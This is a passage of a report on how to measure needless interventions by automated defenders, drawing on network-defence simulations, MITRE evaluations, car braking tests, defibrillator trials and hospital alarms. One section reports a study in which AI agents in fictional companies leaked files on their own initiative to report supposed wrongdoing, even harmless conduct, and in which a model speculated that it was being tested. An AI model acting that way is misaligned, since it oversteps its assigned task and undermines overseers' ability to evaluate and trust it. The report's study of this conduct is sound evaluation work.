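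The result supports a weaker conclusion than that. Removing processes and placing decoys carried no penalty in CAGE 2, so a defender could have used Remove at every step and still scored 0. The defender also had little harmless activity to mistake for an attack. When the attacker and the defender both do nothing, the state of the network does not change at all, so there are no events like an administrator moving files or an employee mistyping a password. The test was also not strictly free of threats, because the attacker starts every episode in control of one computer and the defender cannot remove it from there.

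CAGE 4 has no idle attacker. A trial would be much harder to pass if it combined an idle attacker with CAGE 4's simulated users and their false alerts, and penalised Removes as well as Restores.

Commercial products have faced harder tests. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, regularly tests security vendors' products against imitations of known attackers. MITRE (2024) announced a new focus on false-positive rates in that year's round, which had 19 participants. The testers added harmless activity as background noise. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* points out that this makes it harder for a vendor to do well just by turning up a product's sensitivity.

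According to MITRE, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. If these rates are the shares of harmless and malicious actions flagged, those vendors' products were more likely to flag a harmless action than a malicious one, which is worse than flagging at random. Booth also described products that detected 100% of the attack but had a false-positive rate of 90%. A product that flagged everything would score 100% on both, so these products barely distinguished harmless actions from malicious ones.

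The next round came closer to a threat-free trial. MITRE (2025) put more emphasis on whether products block attackers and contain threats in real time. One of the seven protection tests contained only harmless activity, and any block counted as a mistake. Three vendors (Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos) blocked something, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. Eleven vendors took part in the round, so the failure rate was at least three in eleven. These mistakes were needless interventions, since the products blocked harmless activity instead of only raising alerts.

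MITRE dropped another of the seven tests, in which an attacker tampers with the systems that verify users' identities, because it was too hard to distinguish legitimate administration from the attack. Defenders are most likely to go wrong on activity that testers cannot classify, so leaving it out makes the products look better than they are. A threat-free trial can include such activity because, with no attacker present, the evaluator knows that even the most suspicious change by an administrator is harmless.

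### Tests that makers can prepare for

If a manufacturer knows the harmless cases in advance, it can build a product that handles only those cases. This objection came up over FMVSS 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking systems, which brake a car when they detect an imminent collision. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, so the rule, issued by the road safety regulator NHTSA in 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, includes two tests with nothing to brake for.

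In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those used to cover holes at roadworks. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 mm thick. Such plates are known to cause problems for some sensors. In the other test, the car drives down an empty lane between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart.

The pass mark is a version of the do-nothing baseline. As in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* fails a car if its peak braking is at least 0.25 g more than the driver's own braking would produce. Braking of 0.25 g slows a car by about 9 km/h every second, and the standard allows needless braking below that threshold.

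Several industry groups opposed the tests. One argued that Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, has no such test because a maker could program a car to pass any specific one. Others said that two scenarios are a poor guide to how often a car will brake needlessly on real roads. Consumer Reports and other supporters wanted the tests kept to limit needless braking. NHTSA agreed that the tests were "by no means comprehensive" but replied that being unable to test every circumstance is no reason to test none. It also expects manufacturers to prevent needless braking outside the two scenarios, and warned that it may treat frequent occurrences as a safety defect.

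This reply is convincing for a minimum standard. A car that brakes hard for a steel plate has a fault, whatever it does elsewhere. But a pass is weak evidence of how a car will behave in traffic, because the eCFR text excludes rain, fog, dirty sensors and overhead signs or bridges from testing, and all of these occur in ordinary driving.

Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the rule, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. In its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA also asks for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. An industry lawsuit against the rule had been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

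Security vendors can prepare for tests too. Forrester reports that MITRE's evaluations give vendors a day after the detection rounds to change configurations and retest. According to Prinos and Brush, the published results do not show which settings vendors changed to improve their scores. A customer may therefore be running a more or less aggressive product than the one MITRE tested. An evaluator can make preparation harder by drawing the harmless activity from a large pool, keeping part of it secret and fixing the settings before the trial starts.

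### Agents that follow a story or suspect a test

AI agents pose another difficulty because their behaviour can depend on how their instructions describe the job and whether the situation looks staged. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic published results from Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another. The testing model plays the users and simulates the tools, and a judge model scores the conversation. In one study, the tested models worked as agents in fictional companies, with routine tasks such as summarising documents for a meeting. The files contained evidence of wrongdoing.

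Some models tried to report the wrongdoing on their own initiative, sometimes even when the scenario made it plain that the conduct was harmless. In two such versions, the company was releasing clean water into the sea or adding sugar to sweets. Nobody had assigned these models to act as defenders, and their needless reports could do real damage, since a company cannot take back confidential files once they have leaked. Anthropic suggested that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than a consistent aim of reducing harm.

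The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time for seven models. In the original version, average whistleblowing scores ranged from about 0.25 for GPT-5 to about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.1. When the instructions no longer gave the model freedom to act independently, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05, and every other model's fell to its lowest or nearly its lowest level. Removing the wrongdoing generally had a smaller effect. A company that tests a defender under cautious instructions but tells it to act on its own judgement in service should therefore expect different behaviour.

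A model may also hold back because it suspects a test, in which case a trial will understate how often it intervenes needlessly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour in the same set of tests, but it tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which Anthropic says complicates the comparison with other models. A trial could also overstate needless interventions, because a model may treat a memo about secret dumping in an otherwise dull folder as a cue to act, and a real company's files would contain few such cues. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better or worse at spotting a test.

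### How many clean days are enough?

Suppose the defender makes no needless interventions in a trial. Its true rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. Let p be the chance of a needless intervention on one computer in one day, and n the number of computer-days in the trial. If the computer-days are independent, the chance of seeing no needless intervention is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean trial, the evaluator sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

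p ≈ 3/n.

If a defender makes no needless interventions in n computer-days of testing, its true rate is below 3/n per computer-day, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a defender makes fewer than one needless intervention per 1,000 computer-days, an evaluator needs 3,000 computer-days without one, which takes three days in an office with 1,000 computers.

Under this rule, a small test can establish little. A product that leaves 30 harmless actions alone could still block nearly 1 in 10 such actions. A vehicle that passes over a steel plate ten times without braking could still brake needlessly on up to about a quarter of such plates.

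A short trial can also reject a good defender. A defender with a true rate of 0.5 mistakes per 1,000 computer-days, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 computer-days without a mistake. A longer trial can allow a few mistakes and still support the same claim.

| Needless interventions in the trial | Computer-days needed to show a rate below 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|
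| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

With 10,500 computer-days and up to five mistakes allowed, the same defender's chance of passing rises to about 57%.

Rare and expensive mistakes take the longest to rule out. Suppose again that ten of the office's computers are servers that cost $5,000 each to isolate, and that the defender needlessly isolates one of them about every four days. A three-day trial would find about 72 needless isolations, but about half of such trials would include no servers and so would miss the mistakes that account for two-thirds of the cost. To show that a better defender needlessly isolates each server less than once a year, the evaluator would need three server-years without a needless isolation, or about 110 days with ten servers.

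### When computers share the same mistake

All of this assumes that computer-days are independent, which they rarely are. The office's computers run much the same software and receive the same updates on the same night. If the defender mistakes an update for an attack, it may isolate hundreds of computers within minutes. All 1,000 computers will look fine if no such update arrives during the trial, so testing them all reveals almost nothing more than testing one would.

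A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of computers observed together on a day, and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 for independent computers to 1 for computers that always fail together. If m is 1,000 and ρ is only 0.01, 3,000 computer-days are equivalent to about 273 independent ones. The upper limit on the rate then rises from 1 to about 11 per 1,000 computer-days.

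If ρ is 1, the trial amounts to three observations, one for each day. Three clean days cannot rule out a defender that would shut down the whole office on 63% of days, because such a defender would still have about a 5% chance of producing them (0.37³ ≈ 0.05; the rule of three is inaccurate for so few observations). If the trial has no needless interventions, the evaluator also cannot estimate ρ from it and must rely on experience with similar products or a cautious guess.

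Time and variety therefore matter more than the number of machines. A trial of 100 computers over 30 days has the same 3,000 computer-days as a trial of 1,000 computers over three days, but the longer trial will normally include a monthly round of patches, a payday and several weekends. Running the trial at several companies with different software also helps, because it covers a wider range of normal activity.

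The problem is worst in CAGE 2, where 3,000 episodes against the idle attacker gave each defender 180,000 steps. If the steps were independent, a perfect score would put an upper bound of about 1 in 60,000 steps on the rate of needless Restores. But nothing happens on the network, so the defender sees nearly the same thing in every episode, and if it leaves the network alone once, it will probably do so every time.

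### Testing on a live network

An evaluator who doubts that simulated staff behave like real ones can run the defender on the company's own traffic, recording its decisions without carrying them out. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft's guidance is to start every policy this way, monitor false positives for 30 days and add exceptions for the company's own software before letting the policy block anything. In the office, 30 days would give 30,000 computer-days of real work. An AI agent would also see fewer signs that it was being tested, as long as its instructions and tools looked the same as in service.

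If an evaluator records a defender's decisions without carrying them out, the test shows which server the defender would have isolated but not what would have stopped working. The decisions may also differ from those the defender would make in service. During a long file migration, for example, it might record an order to isolate the same server every five minutes, whereas in service the first order would have cut the server off. That isolation might then have caused failed logins elsewhere that the defender took for another attack.

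Labels also become uncertain again in live traffic, because a real attacker may be present. In 30 days the office's defender would make about 720 needless isolations and three correct ones, and somebody would have to work out which were which. Some cases will stay unsettled. The evaluator can report two counts of needless isolations, one that includes every unsettled case and one that includes none. If the defender is acceptable by either count, the unsettled cases don't affect the verdict.

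A defender that does nothing can pass both a simulated trial without threats and a recording on a quiet network. An idle defender would have scored a perfect 0 against CAGE 2's Sleep attacker, and a vendor could pass MITRE's harmless test by switching off blocking. An evaluator can expose such a defender by mixing quiet days with attacks. Suppose the evaluator runs the test network for 20 days and stages attacks on five of them, chosen at random, without changing the settings or giving the defender any sign of which days they are. The evaluator can then count needless interventions on the 15 quiet days and check on the other five whether the defender still catches attacks.

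In mixed trials, the effects of an attack can carry over into later runs. In Prinos and Brush's early runs, uncleared alerts raised the computers' risk scores, after which Defender contained accounts and isolated machines in later runs. An attack on a test network on Monday could therefore cause needless isolations on Tuesday. An evaluator who wants a clean measurement should reset everything between runs. But defenders at real companies also have to operate in the days after an attack, so it would be worth leaving some runs without a reset to see how prone the defender is to needless action then.

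The last remedy is to give the defender real powers over a few computers and extend them gradually. If the office started with ten laptops, its defender would make about seven needless isolations in the first month, enough to show the problem while disturbing at most seven people. If a better defender made none, the office could conclude only that its rate of needless isolations was probably below 10 per 1,000 computer-days. A month without any on 100 laptops would lower that limit to 1, and a month without any on all 1,000 computers would lower it to 0.1, subject to the same warning about shared mistakes.

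If the company chooses the first laptops at random and leaves the defender in recording mode on the others, it also gets a do-nothing baseline on a live network. The comparison works well for laptops that only their owners use, but badly for a shared server, because isolating the server disrupts people in both groups.

Recording a defender's decisions without carrying them out also costs money, because the defender stops no attacks. At $25 per isolation, the office's defender gains the company about $1,300 a day, so the company would forgo about $39,000 by only recording for a month. If ten of the computers are the $5,000 servers, it would forgo only about $3,000 and would see about seven orders to isolate a server. If it then exempted the servers before switching the defender on, it would recover the $3,000 within three days.

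## How much needless disruption is one stopped threat worth?

Even a company that counts needless isolations perfectly has to decide how many it will accept for each attack the defender stops. At the office's invented prices, the C/L threshold allows 799 needless isolations per stopped attack, and the defender makes only about 250.

Two studies used a comparison group to test this trade-off. One attacked a test network with and without a defender, and the other gave heart patients defibrillators that waited for different lengths of time before acting.

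### A network with and without a defender

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues collected 134 two-hour episodes in which an automated tool attacked a network of 37 virtual machines. In some episodes, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and logged in to other machines remotely. A defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic with other parts of the network, but could not undo either action. At first the simulated staff could switch their computers back on, but this undid so much of the defender's work that the researchers stopped allowing it.

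The experiment included three automated defenders. A rule-based one acted against any machine with an alert. The other two learned in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. A fourth agent did nothing, and five people with experience analysing logs also took the defender's role. The attacker had two versions. "Guided" took the fastest route to the payroll server and bypassed machines that were not on the way, while "Exploratory" chose its targets more randomly and reached many more machines.

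An outside party had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At every time step the defender incurs a cost of

Σ (C + I) over machines the attacker controls + Σ A over machines shut down + Σ A/2 over machines blocked,

and its score is the total for the episode. The first sum is the attack cost and the other two make up the defence cost.

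An employee's computer has a C of 2, an I of 5 and an A of 5. The penalty at each step is therefore 7 points if the attacker controls it, 5 if the defender shuts it down and 2.5 if the defender blocks it. Blocking the computer just in time to keep the attacker out saves 4.5 points a step, enough to offset 1.8 needless blocks of the same length. The ratio is higher if the block also keeps the attacker from moving on, but still far below the office's 799. A file server is a harder case, because the penalty for shutting it down is 4 points a step, the same as for leaving it to the attacker.

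The researchers also measured false alerts by running the network with no attacker and no defender. They counted alerts by "attack step", meaning one thing an attacker might do to one part of the network, such as guessing a password. At each time step, an attack step had on average a 1.7% chance of showing a false alert without simulated staff and a 3.3% chance with them. These small rates add up because the network has many attack steps. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) modelled versions of the same network with about 260 attack steps each, so even a 1% rate produced about three false alerts per time step.

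The table gives the average costs in episodes with simulated staff. The last column, which we calculated ourselves, shows how many times more costly attacks would have to be for the defender to match doing nothing. A figure below 1 means the defender is already better.

| Attacker | Defender | Attack cost | Defence cost | Total | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | |
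| Guided | Rule-based | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 5.7 |
| Guided | Trained on perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 8.1 |
| Guided | Trained on noisy alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3.4 |
| Guided | People (3) | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1.1 |
| Exploratory | Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | |
| Exploratory | Rule-based | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1.1 |
| Exploratory | Trained on perfect alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1.4 |
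| Exploratory | Trained on noisy alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 0.7 |
| Exploratory | People (2) | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 0.1 |

Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing beat all three automated defenders. The noise-trained defender came closest. It reduced the attack cost by 2,883 − 1,655 = 1,228 points, but its own actions added 4,157 points, so attacks would have to be 4,157 ÷ 1,228 = 3.4 times as costly for the defender to break even. This assumes the defender would behave the same way if attacks were costlier, but one trained on higher attack costs would probably act more often.

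Nyberg and colleagues give a lower threshold, writing that attack costs would need to be roughly 30% higher for any of the defenders to be worthwhile against Guided. That is about right for episodes without simulated staff, where the noise-trained defender would be worthwhile if attack costs were 25% higher, but with staff present they would need to be about 240% higher.

Most of the noise-trained defender's 4,157 points were probably needless. Its actions against Guided added up to only 1,541 points when there were no staff to set off false alerts, so about 63% of the total appeared only when staff were present. False alerts also seem to have made the other two automated defenders worse at stopping the attacker. The rule-based defender's attack cost against Guided rose from 931 without staff to 1,479 with them, and the researchers suggest that the attacker gained time while the defender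 dealt with false alerts.

The noise-trained defender beat doing nothing by 2,278 points against the Exploratory attacker. But its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745, and each average comes from only seven or eight episodes, so the lead could be due to chance. It also led by about 3,200 points in episodes without staff, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The human results suggest that so much disruption was unnecessary. Against Exploratory, the two people kept the attack cost to 1,806, almost the same as the defender trained on perfect alerts, with less than a tenth of its defence cost. The three who faced Guided had totals from 2,372 to 3,497, and only one of them did better than doing nothing. Five people are too few to show how well analysts would do in general, and a single two-hour exercise is easier than watching for attacks every day.

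### How far the result depends on the prices

The network's ratings weight availability heavily. If the attacker controls the payroll server, the defender loses 7 points a step, only 1.4 times what it loses by shutting down one employee's computer. Many companies would consider an intruder in the payroll system far worse than one computer being shut down, and for them the noise-trained defender could easily pass its break-even multiple of 3.4. The score also covers only two hours, although stolen data can cause losses for years.

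How far an attack would spread matters as much as the weights given to disruption and attack damage. In the simulator, an unopposed attacker caused a loss of about 81,000 points, and every defender kept the loss below that even with false alerts. A false-alert rate of 1% raised the rule-based defender's loss from about 6,100 points to 61,700, which was still better than having no defender. An evaluator who had only the simulator would have approved all three defenders. On the test network, where an unopposed Guided attacker did much less harm, the same designs led to greater losses than having no defender.

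The study also leaves out quiet periods, because the researchers never deliberately ran a defender without an attacker. In some early runs, a fault left the attack tool doing very little, and the researchers at first credited their defenders for this. They discovered the fault only when they compared the defenders with the agent that does nothing. From then on, they began each day with an undefended run to check that the attacks worked.

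Damage done in quiet periods could change the verdict. Suppose an attack happens once every ten days, as in the office, or in one two-hour period out of 120. If the noise-trained defender did 1,000 points of damage (about a quarter of its defence cost against Guided) in each of the other 119 periods, it would do 119,000 points of damage between attacks. For the defender to break even, Guided attacks would have to be about 100 times as harmful, and Exploratory attacks about 16 times. The 1,000-point figure is a guess, which a threat-free trial could replace with a measurement.

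### Defibrillators that wait

An implanted defibrillator detects dangerously fast rhythms in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, and responds with a burst of rapid pacing pulses or a shock. In ventricular fibrillation the heart stops pumping effectively, and the patient will usually die without a shock. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that is often more regular, may be fatal, tolerable, or end by itself. Sometimes the device treats a fast rhythm that does not come from the ventricles. Cardiologists call this inappropriate therapy, and it is a needless intervention in the sense used so far.

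The MADIT-RIT trial (2012) tested whether defibrillators should wait longer before acting. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three device settings. The patients had a high risk of a potentially fatal arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm) but had not yet had one. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device treated it for each setting.

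| Setting | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the rate of first inappropriate treatments was 79% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, and 76% lower with the delayed setting. The death rate was also 55% lower with the high-rate setting (95% confidence interval 15% to 76% lower). With the delayed setting it was 44% lower, but the interval ran from 70% lower to 2% higher, so that difference could be due to chance.

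A device that holds back more often does not necessarily let more patients die, because many arrhythmias stop without treatment. *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that in one earlier trial, 34% of the fast tachycardias due to be treated with a shock ended while the device was still charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, describe a later analysis of MADIT-RIT in which many arrhythmias ended during a longer wait before treatment. Those that persisted still received treatment, and neither fainting nor deaths increased.

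Treating a real but short-lived arrhythmia is a right action under the four-outcome table at the start of this report, because a threat was present, but it is needless when compared with doing nothing, because the patient would have recovered anyway. Similarly, a network defender may freeze an account just as an intruder gives up on it. An evaluator who counts only actions against harmless activity will therefore underestimate how much of a defender's intervention is needless.

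Treatment can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* warns that an inappropriate shock may set off a new arrhythmia. Pacing can do the same. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review of untreated arrhythmias, cites an analysis of devices from 24 patients who died suddenly. Four of the devices had failed to give a needed shock, and two others had caused a fatal arrhythmia by pacing.

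### What the fall in deaths can and cannot show

Deaths from any cause are a good measure for this trade-off because a death counts the same whether the device missed an arrhythmia or caused one, so nobody has to decide how many needless shocks are as bad as one missed fibrillation. The measure leaves out the pain and anxiety that shocks cause. Because patients got their settings at random, the sickest should have been spread fairly evenly across the groups.

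The trial cannot show that needless treatments killed the extra patients in the conventional group. Only 71 of the 1,500 patients died, 23 of them from causes other than the heart. A later analysis found that patients who had received inappropriate therapy had 2.6 times the risk of death, but those who had received appropriate shocks had 6.3 times the risk. Shocks for dangerous arrhythmias are unlikely to have been that harmful. The patients with the weakest hearts were probably more likely both to receive shocks and to die, and the same may be true of some patients who received needless treatment.

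The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the results "hypothesis generating" and suggested that pacing might be partly to blame. The later analysis offers little support for the pacing explanation, since patients whose only treatment was appropriate pacing had no higher risk of death, though the estimate was imprecise.

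A second randomised trial, ADVANCE III, also found that a longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks, from 11.6 to 5.1 first shocks per 100 patient-years. But mortality was similar, at 5.5 deaths per 100 patient-years with the longer wait and 6.3 with the standard one. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggested that the two trials' results may have differed because they used different delays. In ADVANCE III, fainting from arrhythmias was more common with the longer wait (3.1 against 1.9 per 100 patient-years). This could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a threefold increase. Meta-analyses that combine the trials found fewer deaths and no increase in fainting, according to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*. There is therefore good evidence that moderate waiting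 does not increase deaths, but weaker evidence that it prevents them.

MADIT-RIT and ADVANCE III compared more restraint with less. Neither trial had a group with its devices switched off, so they do not show whether a defibrillator is better than none. Other trials made that comparison, and the answer depends on the patients. Defibrillators improved survival in two large trials that De Sensi and colleagues cite, but not in two others that enrolled patients soon after a heart attack. In one of those, DINAMIT, 12 patients with a defibrillator died of arrhythmias, compared with 29 without one, but total deaths were almost identical. In the other, IRIS, 116 patients with a defibrillator died, compared with 117 without one.

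The devices in DINAMIT seem to have stopped some fatal arrhythmias, but many patients at risk of an arrhythmia were also at risk of dying from heart failure or another heart attack. (Doctors can't always tell which of these killed a patient, so the number of deaths from each cause is uncertain.) Stopping one threat may therefore prevent little loss if another is likely to cause the same loss soon after. In the KTH study, the attacker kept control of its first machine whatever the defender did, so it could try other routes when one was blocked.

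### When restraint goes too far

*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients whose implanted defibrillators were working normally but did not treat ventricular fibrillation in time. Five died, four needed a shock from an external defibrillator, and a delayed shock from the implanted device rescued the other. In nine of the ten, the fibrillation did not meet the criteria that doctors had programmed into the device.

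One patient, a 66-year-old man, had a defibrillator set to treat tachycardia above 190 beats a minute. It detected his fibrillation and began to charge, but it missed some of the weak electrical signals, classified his rhythm as back to normal and cancelled the shock. Thøgersen and colleagues calculate that he would have received the shock if the threshold had been 180, which a clinical trial had tested for that manufacturer's devices.

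Seven of the patients had thresholds that followed general recommendations but that nobody had tested in a published trial of that manufacturer's devices. No patient with trial-validated settings failed to receive a timely first shock. This supports restraint at the levels that trials have tested, but it doesn't support assuming that a setting that is safe on one product is safe on another. A company takes the same kind of risk when it copies another company's confidence threshold to a different security product.

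Ten cases cannot show how often such failures happen, and experts disagree about which mistakes escape notice. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, point out that patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never know it, while doctors record in detail every failure to treat a deadly arrhythmia. They updated their recommended settings after reports of harm but argued that trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. By contrast, *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* argues that hospitals miss many fatal failures because they rarely examine a device after its owner dies. At Barts Heart Centre in London, an internal review of 849 patients found no missed arrhythmias, but staff later learned through their clinic work of six patients who had died unexpectedly without appropriate shocks.

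Both complaints can be true. The known failures are vivid and others are never discovered, so neither case reports nor routine records give a reliable rate. A randomised trial that counts every death avoids both problems because it includes patients whose devices nobody examined.

Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic accepted the trade-off in an editorial on MADIT-RIT. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes him as saying that waiting for certainty would lead to "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but would improve survival overall. Clinicians have been slow to follow. Saleh, Arnold and colleagues, in *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, found that 68.7% of 1,815 devices that European patients received between 2018 and 2022 did not have the restrained settings that guidelines recommend.

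### What decides the question in a given setting

Supporters of aggressive defence can point out that a company's worst attack matters more than its typical one. If each isolation costs $25, the office's defender does about $600 of damage a day, or $219,000 a year. Even if its only benefit were stopping attacks that would each cost the company $50 million, it would be worth running if such attacks would otherwise happen more than once in about 230 years.

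But the defender can also cause a catastrophe. If it mistook a software update for an attack and isolated all 1,000 computers for a working day, the company would lose about $400,000 in wages. If this happened once a year, the defender's yearly damage would rise to about $619,000, and it would be worth running only if the $50 million attack would otherwise happen more often than about once every 80 years. That period would be even shorter if the isolated computers included a few expensive servers or if the company had a contract with penalties for downtime.

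The kind of attack a company expects also matters. On the KTH network with simulated staff, the noise-trained defender scored 2,929 points worse than doing nothing against the Guided attacker and 2,278 points better against the Exploratory one. It would therefore break even if about 56% of attacks were Exploratory. A company has less to gain from an aggressive defender if its network is divided up so that intruders cannot get far than if a single stolen password gives access to everything. If analysts are available to make the decision at reasonable cost, they may be better than either the automated defender or doing nothing.

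A company with many offices could measure some of this by copying the design of MADIT-RIT, assigning cautious and aggressive settings to offices at random and comparing their total losses from all causes. Within a few months it would have a good estimate of the everyday disruption and perhaps of the common attacks. It would almost certainly not see a $50 million attack under either setting, so it would have to judge that risk, but a rough judgement would be enough. If security staff think that such an attack is likely within 20 years, the aggressive setting is worth its cost whether the break-even point is 80 years or 230.

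## Do false alarms harm the people who must answer them?

A company can avoid some needless isolations by having its defender alert a person instead of acting, as the office could do for its servers. A false alarm then interrupts nobody's service, but somebody still has to look at it. After enough false alarms, that person may answer the next one slowly or not at all, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. The damage appears only when a real threat gets a late response, so a record of service lost on the day of the false alarm will not show it.

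### A month of alarms in intensive care

Researchers have studied the problem longest in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood pressure looks abnormal. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month, and their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

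Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types and found that 88.8% were false. An alarm was false if, for example, the monitor reported that a heart had stopped while the blood-pressure trace kept pulsing. Even brushing teeth can produce a signal that resembles a lethal rhythm. When pairs of the nurses separately judged 300 of the alarms, they agreed on 95%.

The 88.8% is the share of alarms that were false. Drew and colleagues call it a "false positive rate", a term that usually means the share of harmless moments that set off an alarm. The figure ranged from 32.3% for ventricular fibrillation alarms to 96.7% for alarms about one kind of slow heartbeat. A single patient, whose heart gave weak electrical signals, produced 45% of the alarms the nurses checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false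 too, so the main result does not depend on one unusual case.

### True alarms that need no action

An alarm can be correct and still require no action from a nurse. The San Francisco monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device was already ending the attacks. Only 12 of the episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, and guidelines advise against drug treatment for shorter ones. Those 12 were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died. The other 156 are like the short-lived arrhythmias that a defibrillator may treat too soon.

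Security alerts have a similar middle category. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% corresponded to real attacks, while 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business explanation. The latter count as false alarms in the sense used here because no threat was present, even though the rules worked as intended.

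False alarms and correct alarms that need no response have different remedies. Better sensors and software can prevent a false alarm caused by toothbrushing. The hospital can prevent a correct alarm about a ten-second arrhythmia only by making the monitor wait longer, which also delays the alarm for an arrhythmia that turns out to be fatal. Many researchers group both kinds together as "non-actionable" because they are much the same to the nurse, who walks to the bed and finds nothing to do.

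### Filming how nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at a children's hospital, using up to six cameras in each patient's room. They recorded 210 hours of care, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. Among alarms about the child's condition, 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward needed action. In intensive care, 75.6% of these alarms were accurate, so most of the alarms that needed no action were accurate too.

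The researchers then studied 647 alarms that could have signalled an emergency and sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window, and counted the child's non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The table gives a statistical model's estimates of the response times, in minutes.

| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
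|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Response times roughly tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The bottom row is the least certain because it is based on 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.5 minutes is 4.3 to 12.7 minutes.

The raw response times on the ward show a more uneven pattern than the model does. For children with 80 or more recent alarms, the median response time was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than the 9.8 minutes for children with the fewest. But a quarter of their alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for children with the fewest. An evaluator who recorded only the median would have found no fatigue on that ward.

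A slow response is sometimes reasonable. A nurse who has visited the same child five times in two hours may know that a sensor is loose, and on a ward where 99% of alarms need no action, a delay usually does no harm. The study also had too few nurses and patients to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each child was. Bonafide and colleagues say their result is consistent with alarm fatigue and needs further study.

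*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only one other study that measured the relationship between alarm counts and response time, on an adult surgical ward. Nurses there took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. However, response time had no association with the number of false alarms. If nurses had slowed down because they no longer believed the monitor, false alarms should have mattered most. The result fits better with nurses having more alarms to answer.

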